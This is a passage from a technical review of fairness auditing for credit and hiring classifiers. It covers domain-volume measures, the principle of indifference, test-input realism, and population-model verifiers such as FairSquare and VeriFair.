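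VSD could still be badly wrong about a particular change. In one trial with the larger networks on the Adult data, shuffling race lowered WSD from 0.030 to 0.023 but raised VSD from 0.18 to 0.39. An auditor who saw only the volumes would have concluded that the treatment of the two groups had become much more unequal. In another trial on Adult, shuffling race lowered VSD and raised WSD.

Comparisons between datasets fail. Among the smaller networks trained on the original data, average VSD was more than three times as high on the Adult data as on COMPAS, while average WSD was four times as high on COMPAS. Every one of these Adult networks had a higher VSD and a lower WSD than every COMPAS network.

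Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues define a model as provably fair if its VSD is below some threshold, but they don't propose a number. If a regulator chose 0.10, one unadjusted COMPAS network would pass with a VSD of 0.065, although its WSD was 0.134. A network trained on the Adult data with added records would fail with a VSD of 0.118, although its WSD was only 0.002. No VSD threshold would pass the second network and fail the first, because the first has the lower VSD. The two measures can differ this much because real people are spread very unevenly across the domain.

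WSD is also an imperfect measure. It omits the people who would gain an approval, and it was computed by integrating on a grid over populations estimated from the same datasets. Some of the disagreement between the measures may come from those choices.

The workshop version makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It presents only the Adult results, which account for four matches in eight trials, but repeats the overall figure of 11 matches in 16 trials. It then concludes that an approach without probabilities "can effectively substitute" when the population is unknown.

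### Later measurements of the same volume

Later researchers have mostly measured this volume under other names and with simpler shapes. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, cite the 2022 method as one of several that divide the domain into polytopes, but they use boxes. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, so they don't need to find corners or run QHull. As in *FairQuant*, splitting the undecided boxes gives a lower and an upper limit on the volume, and the auditor can stop once the limits are close enough.

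The box method can be much faster than a polytope method. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, it took 21 seconds on average, while a polytope method called SpaceScanner took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware. These tests concerned robustness rather than fairness, but the geometric task is similar.

No method is likely to be fast on every network. Boetius and colleagues note that measuring the share of a domain that leads to a given output is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Computing VSD is no easier in general, because for a model that refuses everyone in B, VSD is the volume of A's acceptance region.

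The affected share in *FairQuant* is VSD for a protected attribute with two values. On seven COMPAS networks with between 24 and 10,000 hidden neurons, the tool found that changing race changed the decision for 1.8% to 2.7% of the domain, and it left nothing undecided. The largest network took 101 seconds. This is a smaller advance on networks with 24 or 32 neurons than it sounds, because the domain was tiny. The reported percentages and numbers of counterexamples all fit a domain of 625 pairs of people (17 counterexamples are 2.72% of 625). An auditor with only query access could have obtained the same answer by trying all 1,250 inputs.

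Boxes suit models that combine many decision trees even better than they suit neural networks. Practitioners often prefer these tree ensembles for tables of personal data, and Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measure the affected share for them. Each tree splits the domain using tests such as whether income is below 300. Together, the trees divide it into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score. In a small loan example with three trees, one box contains people with incomes from 300 to 600 on a scale of 0 to 1,000 and ages below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. If race is left out, this box fills 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the domain. A solver finds the pairs of boxes that contain disagreements, so the method doesn't have to check every pair.

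Zhao and colleagues also let the two people in a pair differ slightly in other features, such as income. Fairify's relaxed queries allow such differences too, but a model that satisfies them cannot use income at all. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by considering only inputs where the model's confidence exceeds a chosen level, which excludes borderline applicants from the measurement. If the two-threshold lender's model had low confidence throughout the band from 40 to 50 thousand, the measurement could exclude its entire disagreement set.

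Star sets are still used, but to certify predictions for individual people. Tumlin and colleagues describe a tool that certified, for 87% to 89% of the people tested from the Adult data, that changing the protected attribute would not change the prediction. It took under a second per person. When the other features could also vary by up to 0.10, the certified share fell to between 22% and 27%. These are shares of records, not of volume, so an auditor without records could not calculate them. Tumlin and colleagues list group fairness as future work.

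## What equal weighting measures and what it misses

For the two-threshold lender, equal weighting gives an affected share of 10%. That is a fact about the domain, but an auditor usually wants to know about people: how many applicants would get a different answer if they belonged to the other group, and how far apart the groups' acceptance rates are. Getting from the domain to the people takes an argument:

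- Without data, the auditor has no reason to think that any valid input is more common than another.
- Without such a reason, the auditor should treat all inputs as equally likely, in both groups.
- The affected share of the domain is therefore an estimate of the affected share of applicants, and the gap under equal weights is an estimate of the real gap.

The claim that an auditor knows nothing about the input distribution is the easiest to refute. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test input in which a bank lends to a 10-year-old, and anyone can tell without a dataset that such customers are rarer than 40-year-olds. *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) expresses doubt that people ever have no evidence at all, outside artificial examples. Even with a coin, they have their own experience, other people's testimony and some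 physics. An auditor could accept this but reply that such knowledge is too vague to turn into numbers, so equal weights are the neutral default.

### Which inputs count as alike

The neutral default has a long history in philosophy. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticized it, named it the *principle of indifference* in 1921. Under this principle, alternatives have equal probability if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another. This works well for a prize behind one of three doors, but it can give conflicting probabilities when there is more than one way to describe the alternatives.

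Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has faces of 1/4 of a square foot, so if all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. The event is the same each time, and we have no more reason to treat all lengths as equally likely than all areas or all volumes.

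The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the original paradoxes of this kind in the 1880s. In the best-known one, the problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Shackel (2024) explains in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* that the probability is 1/3 if we treat all angles of the chord as equally likely, 1/2 if we do so for the points where it crosses a radius, and 1/4 if we do so for the positions of its midpoint.

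The affected share of a domain behaves like the cubes. The table compares the two-threshold lender with a second lender, who treats the groups differently only at incomes below 2 thousand:

| Description of income | Affected share, thresholds of 40 and 50 | Affected share, second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Income, from 0 to 100 thousand | 10% | 2% |
| Square root of income, from 0 to 10 | 7.5% | 14% |
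| Income, from 0 to 1,000 thousand | 1% | 0.2% |

Every applicant gets the same answer whichever description the auditor uses. Raising the income cap divides both shares by ten, so the two-threshold lender still looks worse, but taking square roots of income reverses the order. Rescaling income is also common in practice, since developers often take logarithms of incomes before training a model. On a logarithmic scale, the band from 40 thousand to 50 thousand fills 4.8% of the range from 1 thousand to 100 thousand and 9.7% of the range from 10 thousand to 100 thousand.

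Categories cause the same problem. The probability theorist Terrence Fine argued that anyone ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about its subdivisions, yet assigning equal probabilities gives different results depending on which set they start from. Suppose a model treats the groups differently only when applicants are married. Under equal weighting, this affects half of all inputs if the form offers "married" and "not married", but only a quarter if it splits the unmarried into single, divorced and widowed.

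Physicists faced a similar choice about what to count. They can derive three different sets of statistics, depending on how they divide up the ways particles can occupy states before treating the resulting possibilities as equally likely. Bose–Einstein statistics describe photons, Fermi–Dirac statistics describe electrons, and Maxwell–Boltzmann statistics describe no known particle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could have worked out which statistics describe which particles without evidence.

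### Attempts to save the principle

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by adding a rule that two versions of a problem involving the same knowledge should get the same probabilities. Sometimes only one assignment satisfies this rule. To apply it to an income feature, the auditor would have to decide which changes of scale leave the problem the same, which already requires a view about how incomes work. Shackel argued in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) that Jaynes's rule does not resolve even the chord problem.

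Other repairs have done no better. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that the right answer for the chords was 1/4, and he corrected the calculation that gave 1/2 so that it gave 1/4 instead. Shackel shows that the same correction turns the answer of 1/3 into 1/7. Some statisticians prefer the principle of *maximum entropy*, which selects the most spread-out distribution consistent with what is known. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, find that it does not escape the paradox either. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox as a proof that probabilities assigned in this way can change when someone merely relabels the same events, which is what happens to the lender's 10%.

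Defenders of indifference reply that equal weights add no information, and that any other assignment would imply knowledge the person lacks. Critics say that a person who knows nothing should use a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, or no probability at all. An auditor who followed the critics would report that between 0% and 100% of applicants are affected. This avoids false precision but is as uninformative as the worst-case gap.

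Whoever writes the list of valid inputs partly controls the result, because a developer could cut the affected share from 10% to 1% by raising the income cap on the form, without changing the model. A regulator who wanted to set a limit on the affected share would first have to fix the ranges, scales and categories of the inputs.

### How much of the domain describes anyone

Even with an agreed description, most of a large domain may contain no people. Suppose that real applicants' values cover 80% of each feature's range. Applicants then fill at most 0.8³, or about 51%, of the domain's volume with three features, and at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, with 20. The true share is even smaller because real features are related (no 20-year-old has 30 years of work experience).

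The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that the affected share of the domain can be a poor guide to how many people are affected. If a model treats the groups differently in 1% of a domain with 20 such features, those inputs could all lie outside the region where people are, or they could fill 87% of it. The share of people affected also depends on how unevenly people are spread within that region.

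The input domains in published tests are so much larger than the datasets that a random input will almost never match a real person's record. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025), the number of possible inputs ranges from 9.2 million for the smallest dataset to 4.13 × 10¹⁵ for the largest, or about half a million for every person alive. By comparison, the largest of the 12 tabular datasets in *Contexts Matter* (2024) has 284,556 records, and the Adult census data has 45,222. These counts don't measure how many inputs are impossible, because an input that matches no record can still be realistic.

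Xiao and colleagues provide a direct test of whether the affected share of the domain estimates the affected share of people. For four neural networks, one for each dataset, they measured how often changing the protected attribute could change the decision, first for random inputs and then for the records in the dataset. They also measured the demographic parity gap:

| Dataset and attribute | Random inputs affected | Real records affected | Parity gap |
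|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 7.13% | 16.31% | 0.09 |
| Adult, age | 10.72% | 26.92% | 0.21 |
| German Credit, gender | 14.09% | 15.50% | 0.07 |
| German Credit, age | 41.96% | 42.17% | 0.00 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 25.79% | 27.94% | 0.23 |
| Medical expenditure survey, gender | 7.78% | 11.72% | 0.08 |

Random inputs gave the lower figure every time. The difference was small on German Credit, but on the Adult data the figure was less than half the true share. Critics of these tests usually worry about the opposite error, that strange inputs exaggerate discrimination. Earlier research cited by Xiao and colleagues found that a trained network's decision boundary tends to run close to most of the real data, which likely explains the gap. Far from the data, the network's score is often so high or so low that changing someone's race doesn't change the decision, so including those inputs lowers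 the figure.

Results from four networks are not enough to show that equal weighting always underestimates, since a model could just as well behave erratically where it had no training data. An auditor without records cannot tell whether a particular model resembles the German Credit network or the Adult one.

### How realistic the test inputs are

Xiao and colleagues also scored how closely the discriminatory inputs from different search methods resemble the real data. The score averages how well the inputs match the distribution of each feature and the relationships between pairs of features, with 100% being a perfect match. AEQUITAS, which starts from random inputs as Themis does and then searches near the discriminatory ones, averaged 58%. Two other methods that need only queries scored 49% and 55%, and three that use the network's internal calculations scored about 69%.

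The paper's own method, LIMI, scored between 80% and 83%. It uses a *generative adversarial network*, a model that learns to imitate real records, to produce inputs close to the decision boundary. The generator learns from the original dataset, so an auditor who lacks that dataset can't use LIMI in this form.

These scores are better evidence of which methods produce more realistic inputs than of how many of those inputs could exist. Inputs that all describe plausible people could still score below 100%, because the people a model discriminates against may differ from everyone else in the dataset.

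Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, used a Themis-style test of sex discrimination on a model trained on the Adult data, picked 100 test cases at random, and judged by hand which other features should change along with sex. One case was a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose recorded relationship was "husband". Changing only his sex turned a favourable prediction into an unfavourable one. Also changing "husband" to "wife" made it favourable again, so the original finding was a false alarm.

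The simple test had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%, which is consistent with 10 false alarms among 49 harmless cases and 14 misses among 51 discriminatory ones. It would then have flagged 47 cases when the right number was 51. That total is nearly correct, even though the test was wrong about 24 of the 100 cases, because the false alarms offset most of the misses. The errors might not cancel as closely on another model. An auditor who wanted only a rate might be satisfied with this result, but one who wanted to show a court a particular example would not.

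Hand-checking depends on people agreeing about what is realistic. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to take a man in the data and build a realistic female counterpart who would receive an unfavourable prediction. Nine succeeded, and classmates assessed their answers 12 times. In all 12 assessments, the classmates accepted that the counterpart could exist, but in six they said she was too different from the man for a fair comparison. The students also disagreed about whether a separated person could still be a husband or wife.

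Other researchers report the same weakness. *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity* (Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues, 2024) concludes from a preliminary evaluation that many of the discriminatory inputs that leading methods find may be invalid. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that unrealistic counterparts can make a model look more discriminatory than it is, and suggests adding rules, such as one that nobody below a certain age is married. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) changes related features along with the protected attribute when testing rule-based programs, though for neural networks it also uses a version of Themis.

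### What disappears when both groups get the same distribution

Equal weighting gives both groups the same distribution, so no feature can carry information about group membership. Better rules about individual people would not fix this. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) finds no male wives or female husbands in the Adult data, but under equal weighting half of all wives are men and half of all husbands are women. These combinations make up a sixth of the domain, because the relationship feature has six categories.

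To see what this does to the gap, split it into two parts as before, but this time by adding and subtracting P_B(R_A), the share of B that A's rule would approve:

gap = [P_A(R_A) − P_B(R_A)] + [P_B(R_A) − P_B(R_B)]

The first bracket, the *proxy part*, applies A's acceptance region to both populations. The second, the *treatment part*, applies both regions to B's population. The two-threshold lender gives these results:

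| Population | Proxy part | Treatment part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| B richer | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| A richer | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Equal weighting | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the case where B is richer, A's rule approves 50% of A and would approve 80% of B, so the proxy part of the gap is −0.30. B's own rule approves only 70% of B, which makes the treatment part +0.10. The two parts sum to −0.20, but equal weighting measures only the treatment part, so its gap has the wrong sign here.

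Under equal weighting, P_A and P_B are the same distribution, so the two terms in the first bracket are equal and the proxy part is zero for every model and domain. More queries, a solver, or an exact volume can't change this, because the error comes from the definition, not the estimate.

The gap can be split in more than one way. The earlier decomposition used B's rule for the proxy part and A's population for the treatment part. It agrees with the split above for this lender because 10% of each group earn between 40 and 50 thousand. If only 2% of A earned in that range and 40% earned more, with B as in the "B richer" row, the gap would be −0.28. The split above would then give a proxy part of −0.38 and a treatment part of +0.10, while the earlier one would give −0.30 and +0.02. Under equal weighting, both give a proxy part of zero.

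Equal weighting can miss most of the parity gap. Xiao and colleagues retrained their networks on the discriminatory inputs each search method found. On the Adult data, retraining with LIMI's inputs cut the share of random inputs affected by race from 7.13% to 2.51%, and the share of real records from 16.31% to 8.63%. The parity gap fell only from 0.09 to 0.08, probably because most of it came from proxies. On the Bank Marketing data, retraining with inputs from ExpGA, one of the query-only methods, lowered both shares slightly but raised the parity gap between age groups from 0.23 to 0.28.

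*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* cites earlier research in which individual and group fairness were correlated. The two can easily correlate when unequal treatment causes much of the gap between groups, but these results show that an auditor can't rely on that correlation. Xiao and colleagues also report that the protected attributes in their datasets are not significantly correlated with the other features, with an average correlation of 0.09 in the Adult data. But an average over a dozen features can hide one that almost determines a protected attribute, and in this dataset the words "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex.

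### Reasons to test the whole domain anyway

Full-domain testing can find faults that would never appear in data on a company's current customers. Suppose everyone who now applies to the two-threshold lender earns more than 60 thousand. The lender's records would show no unequal treatment, but 29 random incomes, each tested for both groups, would have a 95% chance of including at least one between 40 and 50 thousand. The fault would matter as soon as the lender opened a branch in a poorer town.

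This argument holds despite the objections because one realistic counterexample is enough, however the auditor weights the inputs. It holds even in large domains. In the example with 20 features, about 2,600 random tests would reveal a fault affecting a tenth of the realistic region at least once, again with 95% probability. The auditor would still have to separate the realistic cases from the others, and a directed search may find far more of them. In an hour of testing for gender discrimination on the Adult data, AEQUITAS found 3,484 discriminatory inputs and LIMI found 86,065.

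Another defence is that equal weighting does not inherit the bias of a sample. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues note that test data may miss part of the population, and a lender that has turned away poor applicants for years may well have few records of them. But equal weighting has its own bias, toward whatever inputs the form's ranges and categories make common, and this can be much larger. If real people fill 1% of the domain, equal weighting places 99% of its weight on inputs that match nobody, so its total variation distance from the real population is at least 0.99, where the maximum is 1. A borrowed sample of real people is likely to be much closer to that population.

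Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues seem to accept part of this criticism, since they weight one of their measures by the population "to discount differences in behaviour for unrealistic sets of features". Reporting a volume is reasonable when there is no better option, but the volume still doesn't estimate what happens to applicants.

The most useful defence of equal weighting is that it can rank versions of one model. If the domain and its description stay fixed, much of the distortion is the same for every version. In the 16 trials described earlier, volume usually put networks trained for the same task in the right order. The retrained networks of Xiao and colleagues also support this defence. Each of the six combinations in the table above has six versions of the network, the original and five retrained ones, which makes 90 pairs in total. Random inputs and real records gave the same order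 for 76 of those pairs, and the same best version for all six combinations.

That evidence concerns only unequal treatment, and it could weaken if developers optimised for the ranking. Removing disagreements in parts of the domain that contain no people would improve a model's score without helping any applicant.

Some versions of a model can be ranked without weights. If the lender's thresholds change from 40 and 50 to 49 and 50, the new disagreement set lies inside the old one, so the share of people affected can't rise in any population or on any scale of income. Equal weights are needed only when each version treats the groups differently on some inputs where the other does not. The ranking may then depend on the scale, as it did for the two lenders compared by income and by its square root.

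An auditor with only the model can show that the lender treats the groups differently between 40 and 50 thousand, and that thresholds of 49 and 50 thousand would treat them more equally. The auditor needs some information about who applies before claiming that 10% of applicants are affected, or that A's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's.

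## Supplying a population model

An auditor without records can still state assumptions about who applies. A *population model* is an explicit probability distribution over a classifier's inputs, which the auditor uses in place of data. The three populations used earlier for the two-threshold lender are small examples, since each gives the share of each group in three income bands. After choosing a population model, the auditor can calculate the acceptance rates and the gap between them.

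In *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues proposed that a government agency publish a population model, for instance one based on census data. Any organisation that used an algorithm for important decisions, such as hiring, would then have to measure the algorithm's fairness against that model. The researchers preferred this to testing on a particular dataset, which may not represent the people the algorithm will be used on.

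The idea of supplying a population model comes from program verification, where a proof that software works correctly starts from a *precondition*, a statement about the inputs the software will receive. An ordinary precondition might rule out applicants who are both women and priests. A population model also assigns a probability to every possible kind of applicant.

### A hiring program that ignores ethnicity

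Their example is a program that decides whether to hire an applicant based on the rank of their college (lower is better) and their years of work experience. It hires everyone from the top five colleges, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus 5. Someone from the 20th-ranked college therefore needs more than 15 years of experience.

The population model is also a short program, which generates imaginary applicants as follows:

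- draw an ethnicity score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and count everyone above 10 (about 16% of applicants) as the minority;
- draw a college rank with mean 25 and standard deviation 10;
- draw years of experience with mean 10 and standard deviation 5;
- if the applicant belongs to the minority, add 5 to the college rank.

This is only a sketch of a population. About 2% of its applicants have a negative number of years of experience.

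The fairness test uses the ratio of the two acceptance rates instead of their difference:

P(hired | minority) / P(hired | not minority) > 0.9

We can calculate the rates in this example by hand. For applicants outside the minority, experience minus rank has a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of about 11.2, so the program hires 18.6% of them. For the minority, the mean is −20, and the program hires 9.0%. The ratio is 0.48, so the program fails the test even though ethnicity is not one of its inputs. The last step in the population model makes college rank a proxy for ethnicity, and without that step the ratio would be exactly 1.

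Albarghouthi and colleagues repair the program by multiplying experience by five before subtracting the rank. The new version passes, with acceptance rates of about 82% and 87%, a ratio of 0.95. But it passes largely because it hires so many applicants. If the employer raised the hiring threshold until the program again hired 18.6% of applicants outside the minority, the ratio would be about 0.72 and the program would fail.

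### How FairSquare reaches a verdict

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, present FairSquare, a tool that proves or disproves such statements automatically. It first rewrites the ratio without conditional probabilities:

ratio = [P(hired and minority) × P(not minority)] / [P(hired and not minority) × P(minority)]

FairSquare then translates the hiring program and the population model into a single logical formula, in which the outputs of the population model are the inputs of the hiring program. Three random draws determine each applicant, so every applicant is a point in three-dimensional space. The applicants who are hired and not in the minority fill a region of that space. The probability FairSquare needs is the volume of this region, weighted by how likely each point is. (Plain volume would give every point the same weight.)

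The region's slanted sides make its weighted volume hard to calculate directly. A box is much easier because the three draws are independent, which makes its probability the product of the probabilities for its three sides. The applicants' features can still be correlated, because the population model can change one feature according to another after the draws, as it does with college rank.

A solver therefore searches for boxes that fit inside the region. For example, the program hires everyone with a college rank of 15 or better and more than 10 years of experience. The non-minority applicants in this group form a box with a probability of 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.50, or about 6.7%. FairSquare adds this to its running total and requires the next box not to overlap the first. A second box could contain applicants with a rank of 10 or better and between 5 and 10 years of experience, which adds 1.9%.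 The total of 8.6% is a lower limit on the true probability, 15.6%.

Boxes outside the region give an upper limit in the same way, since their total probability cannot exceed 1 minus the true value. FairSquare does this for all four probabilities and recalculates the limits on the ratio after each round. It stops once both limits are on the same side of the threshold, usually long before they narrow to the exact ratio.

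A solver could spend too long finding boxes that contain almost nobody. FairSquare therefore approximates each normal curve with a five-step staircase, which the solver can handle, and searches for boxes with a large area under the staircase. It also extends each box as far as possible. The staircase affects only the speed, because FairSquare calculates each box's probability from the original curve. With enough time, the limits converge to the true ratio, so the tool can decide any case unless the ratio exactly equals the threshold.

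The boxes can also serve as a certificate. An outside party can check that they lie in the right region and then add up their probabilities, without repeating the search.

### One classifier, two verdicts

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 13 classifiers trained on the Adult census data, imagining that an employer would use the predicted income to set salaries. The classifiers were five decision trees, five support vector machines (SVMs), which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and three neural networks with one or two hidden neurons. A classifier passed if women received high salaries at more than 0.85 times the rate for men.

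The FairSquare evaluation combined each classifier with three population models fitted to the same data. The first treats all features as independent. The second is a *Bayesian network*, which specifies which features depend on which others and with what probabilities. The third is the same network with an added constraint on two of the features. FairSquare solved 32 of the resulting 39 problems within its time limits, proving the classifier fair in 21 and unfair in 11.

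All 11 problems that it solved with independent features were fair. With the Bayesian network, six of the 11 solved problems were unfair, as were five of ten with the added constraint. These are some of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Independent features | Bayesian network | Network with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 4 conditions | 79% | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
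| Tree with 16 conditions | 79% | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| The same tree, adjusted to favour women | 76% | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Tree with 44 conditions | 82% | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| SVM with 4 features | 79% | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| SVM with 5 features | 79% | Fair | Unfair | Not settled |
| Network with 1 hidden neuron | 65% | Fair | Fair | Fair |

(At one point the paper's text describes the largest tree as undecided under the Bayesian network, but its results table and totals count it as unfair.)

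Of the decision trees, only the adjusted version uses sex. If the other features are independent of sex, a tree that doesn't use sex must have a ratio of 1, because both groups have the same distribution of those features. FairSquare took about a minute to prove this for the largest tree, although it follows directly from the independence assumption. Albarghouthi and colleagues call the independent population model a trivial case and include it as a baseline.

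An auditor could easily make this assumption by accident, because published statistics often give the distribution of each feature separately, such as the ages of the population or the share with a degree. Multiplying these figures together produces a population that looks realistic one feature at a time, but in which no feature can be a proxy. More accurate figures for individual features do not fix this, and equal weighting has the same defect.

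The adjusted tree in the table changes 15% of its low-salary decisions for women to high ones. This reduces disparate impact enough for the tree to pass under all three population models, but it introduces disparate treatment, since the decision now depends on sex. A similar adjustment to the SVM with four features also passed all three. The test sets no upper limit on the ratio, so it doesn't penalise these adjustments.

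### Sampling from the population model

FairSquare needs the classifier's full code and scales poorly. Under the independent model, it ran out of time on the six-feature SVM after establishing only that the ratio was between 0.02 and 35. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) replaces the boxes with sampling. Its tool, VeriFair, needs only black-box access to the classifier. It draws imaginary applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on them and keeps a running estimate of each group's acceptance rate, stopping when the ratio is clearly above or below the threshold.

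The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as clear. An ordinary margin of error applies to a sample size chosen in advance. A tester who checks after every applicant, and stops as soon as the result looks decisive, has many chances to be misled by a lucky run. Bastani and colleagues criticise Themis for ignoring this problem. VeriFair uses a wider margin that remains valid whenever the tool stops. After n applicants from one group, it is

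margin = √[(0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)) / n]

where δ is the allowed chance that the true rate lies outside the margin. VeriFair divides its total allowance for error equally between the two groups. With 10,000 applicants per group and a total allowance of 5%, each rate is within about 2.6 percentage points. With an allowance of one in ten billion, the margin is 4.2 points. Restoring the smaller margin takes about 2.7 times as many applicants, so near-certainty is surprisingly cheap.

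Using that allowance of one in ten billion, VeriFair settled all 39 FairSquare problems in under 200 seconds each, finding 25 fair and 14 unfair. All 13 classifiers passed with independent features, and the same seven failed under both versions of the Bayesian network. When Bastani and colleagues ran FairSquare themselves, it settled 35 problems, and the two tools agreed on all 35.

In the complete results, seven of the 11 unadjusted classifiers failed under the Bayesian networks, and all seven had a training accuracy of at least 79%. The four that passed had at most 74%, which is below the accuracy of about 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. These four may have treated women and men alike because they had learned little from the features.

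Two of the classifiers that failed, the largest tree and the largest SVM, passed a different test, *path-specific causal fairness*. This test leaves out any effect that sex has on the decision through years of education. It also limits the difference between the acceptance rates rather than their ratio, which makes it easier to pass when few people of either sex get a high salary. The education adjustment may therefore not be the reason the two classifiers passed.

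Sampling also works for much larger systems. Bastani and colleagues tested a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs. Their population model consisted of two generative networks, one for sketches from the United States and one for sketches from other countries, and together with the classifier it had about 16 million parameters. Because the generators were trained only on drawings of dogs, the correct answer was always "dog", so VeriFair could test equal opportunity without separate labels.

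The classifier recognised foreign sketches of dogs at about 0.59 times the rate for American ones. VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches to determine that the classifier failed a threshold of 0.85. With the threshold set at 0.59, almost exactly the true ratio, VeriFair had not produced a result after 96 hours.

### Stochastic satisfiability and faster boxes

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) turns the problem into *stochastic satisfiability*. Some variables in a logical formula take random values with given probabilities, and a solver calculates the probability that the formula is true. If the random variables are an applicant's features and the formula describes the classifier's approvals, that probability is an acceptance rate.

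The solver can also find the values of the protected attributes that make this rate highest or lowest. This identifies the most and least favoured groups, which is useful when groups combine several attributes, such as race, sex and age. The probabilities still have to come from a population model.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius et al., 2025) presents PV, a verifier that uses boxes again but finds them without a solver. PV uses the box-splitting method described earlier, but adds up the boxes' probabilities instead of their volumes and splits the boxes that contain the most people first. This *branch-and-bound* method gives limits that are certain, unlike VeriFair's.

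On the neural networks from the FairSquare evaluation, PV settled four problems that FairSquare could not settle in 15 minutes. Where both tools succeeded, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. These networks were tiny, so Boetius and colleagues created a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from the newer American census data in *Retiring Adult*. Its eight versions use one to eight features. The smallest uses only sex, and the largest adds features such as age, education and weekly working hours. The task is to verify demographic parity between the sexes under a Bayesian network fitted to the data.

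With three features or fewer, trying every possible input was faster than PV. The number of possible inputs grows from 38,000 with four features to 2.4 billion with eight. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, PV solved each version with up to seven features in under 30 minutes, but did not finish the eight-feature version within an hour. These networks had ten hidden neurons. With four features, increasing the number of hidden neurons to 10,000 barely affected the running time.

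That last result may not hold generally, because the larger networks were no better at predicting income from four features, and their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated. Still, for small tables of data, the number of features seems to limit PV more than the number of neurons does. PV probably couldn't handle a credit model with 20 features unless the model was very simple. Boetius and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal neurons instead, but this produces regions that are not boxes, and their probabilities take a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits this way.

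### Who should write the population model

Whoever writes the population model has a great deal of control over the verdict. In the hiring example, the ratio is 0.48 because minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower on average. It would rise above 0.9 if the difference were less than about 0.8 places. A company that wrote its own population model could pass by understating this difference or leaving it out, and the rest of the proof would still be correct.

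A public agency has less reason to do this, and a single published population model would let a regulator compare companies on the same terms. But a census describes residents, who may differ from a lender's applicants. Wealthy people may rarely apply to a particular lender, and the lender may advertise more to one group than to another. The census also lacks many of the features that credit models use, such as past missed payments. Someone would have to add these features and specify how they relate to race or sex, and those relationships determine whether the features are proxies.

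A national model could also be wrong for every local branch. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, for example, got the wrong gap for Californians when they used census records from other states. A published model would need regional versions and regular updates. Companies could tune their classifiers to pass fairness tests on the published population without improving them for actual applicants.

An auditor who trusts neither source could choose the population that makes the classifier look worst. Without restrictions, this search leads back to the worst-case gap, so the auditor has to limit it to plausible populations. In the hiring example, the difference in college rank might be anywhere from zero to five places, which gives ratios from 1 down to 0.48. The auditor could then report that the program passes only if the difference is below 0.8 places. This is more useful than a single verdict because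 an employer or regulator can check it against evidence.

### Fitting the population model to the training data

The income tests of FairSquare, VeriFair and PV used population models fitted to the datasets that the classifiers' training records came from. Bastani and colleagues write that population models "can easily be obtained by fitting a density estimation model" to the data. This is true for a developer, but an outside auditor usually lacks that data. Someone who has the data could also run the classifier on the records and count the decisions.

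A fitted model has some advantages over counting. It can estimate the probability of combinations that are rare or absent in the records, and a company might share the model, or synthetic records drawn from it, when it would not share the real records. But the model keeps the weaknesses of the data, such as a shortage of records about people the lender has long turned away.

A population model also keeps the sampling error of the records used to build it. A model that closely matched one of the misleading samples of Georgia parolees described earlier would have the same error, and a verifier could then prove the wrong conclusion. VeriFair's one-in-ten-billion chance of error covers only the imaginary applicants it draws from the model, so drawing millions more would not correct a mistake in the underlying records.

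Fitting can also introduce errors. A Bayesian network with a simple structure leaves out some of the relationships between features, and if one of these connects a feature to the protected attribute, part of the proxy effect disappears. FairSquare's independent model is the extreme case because it leaves out all of them. Although this model was fitted to real census records, seven classifiers passed the fairness check under it and then failed when the population model included correlations.

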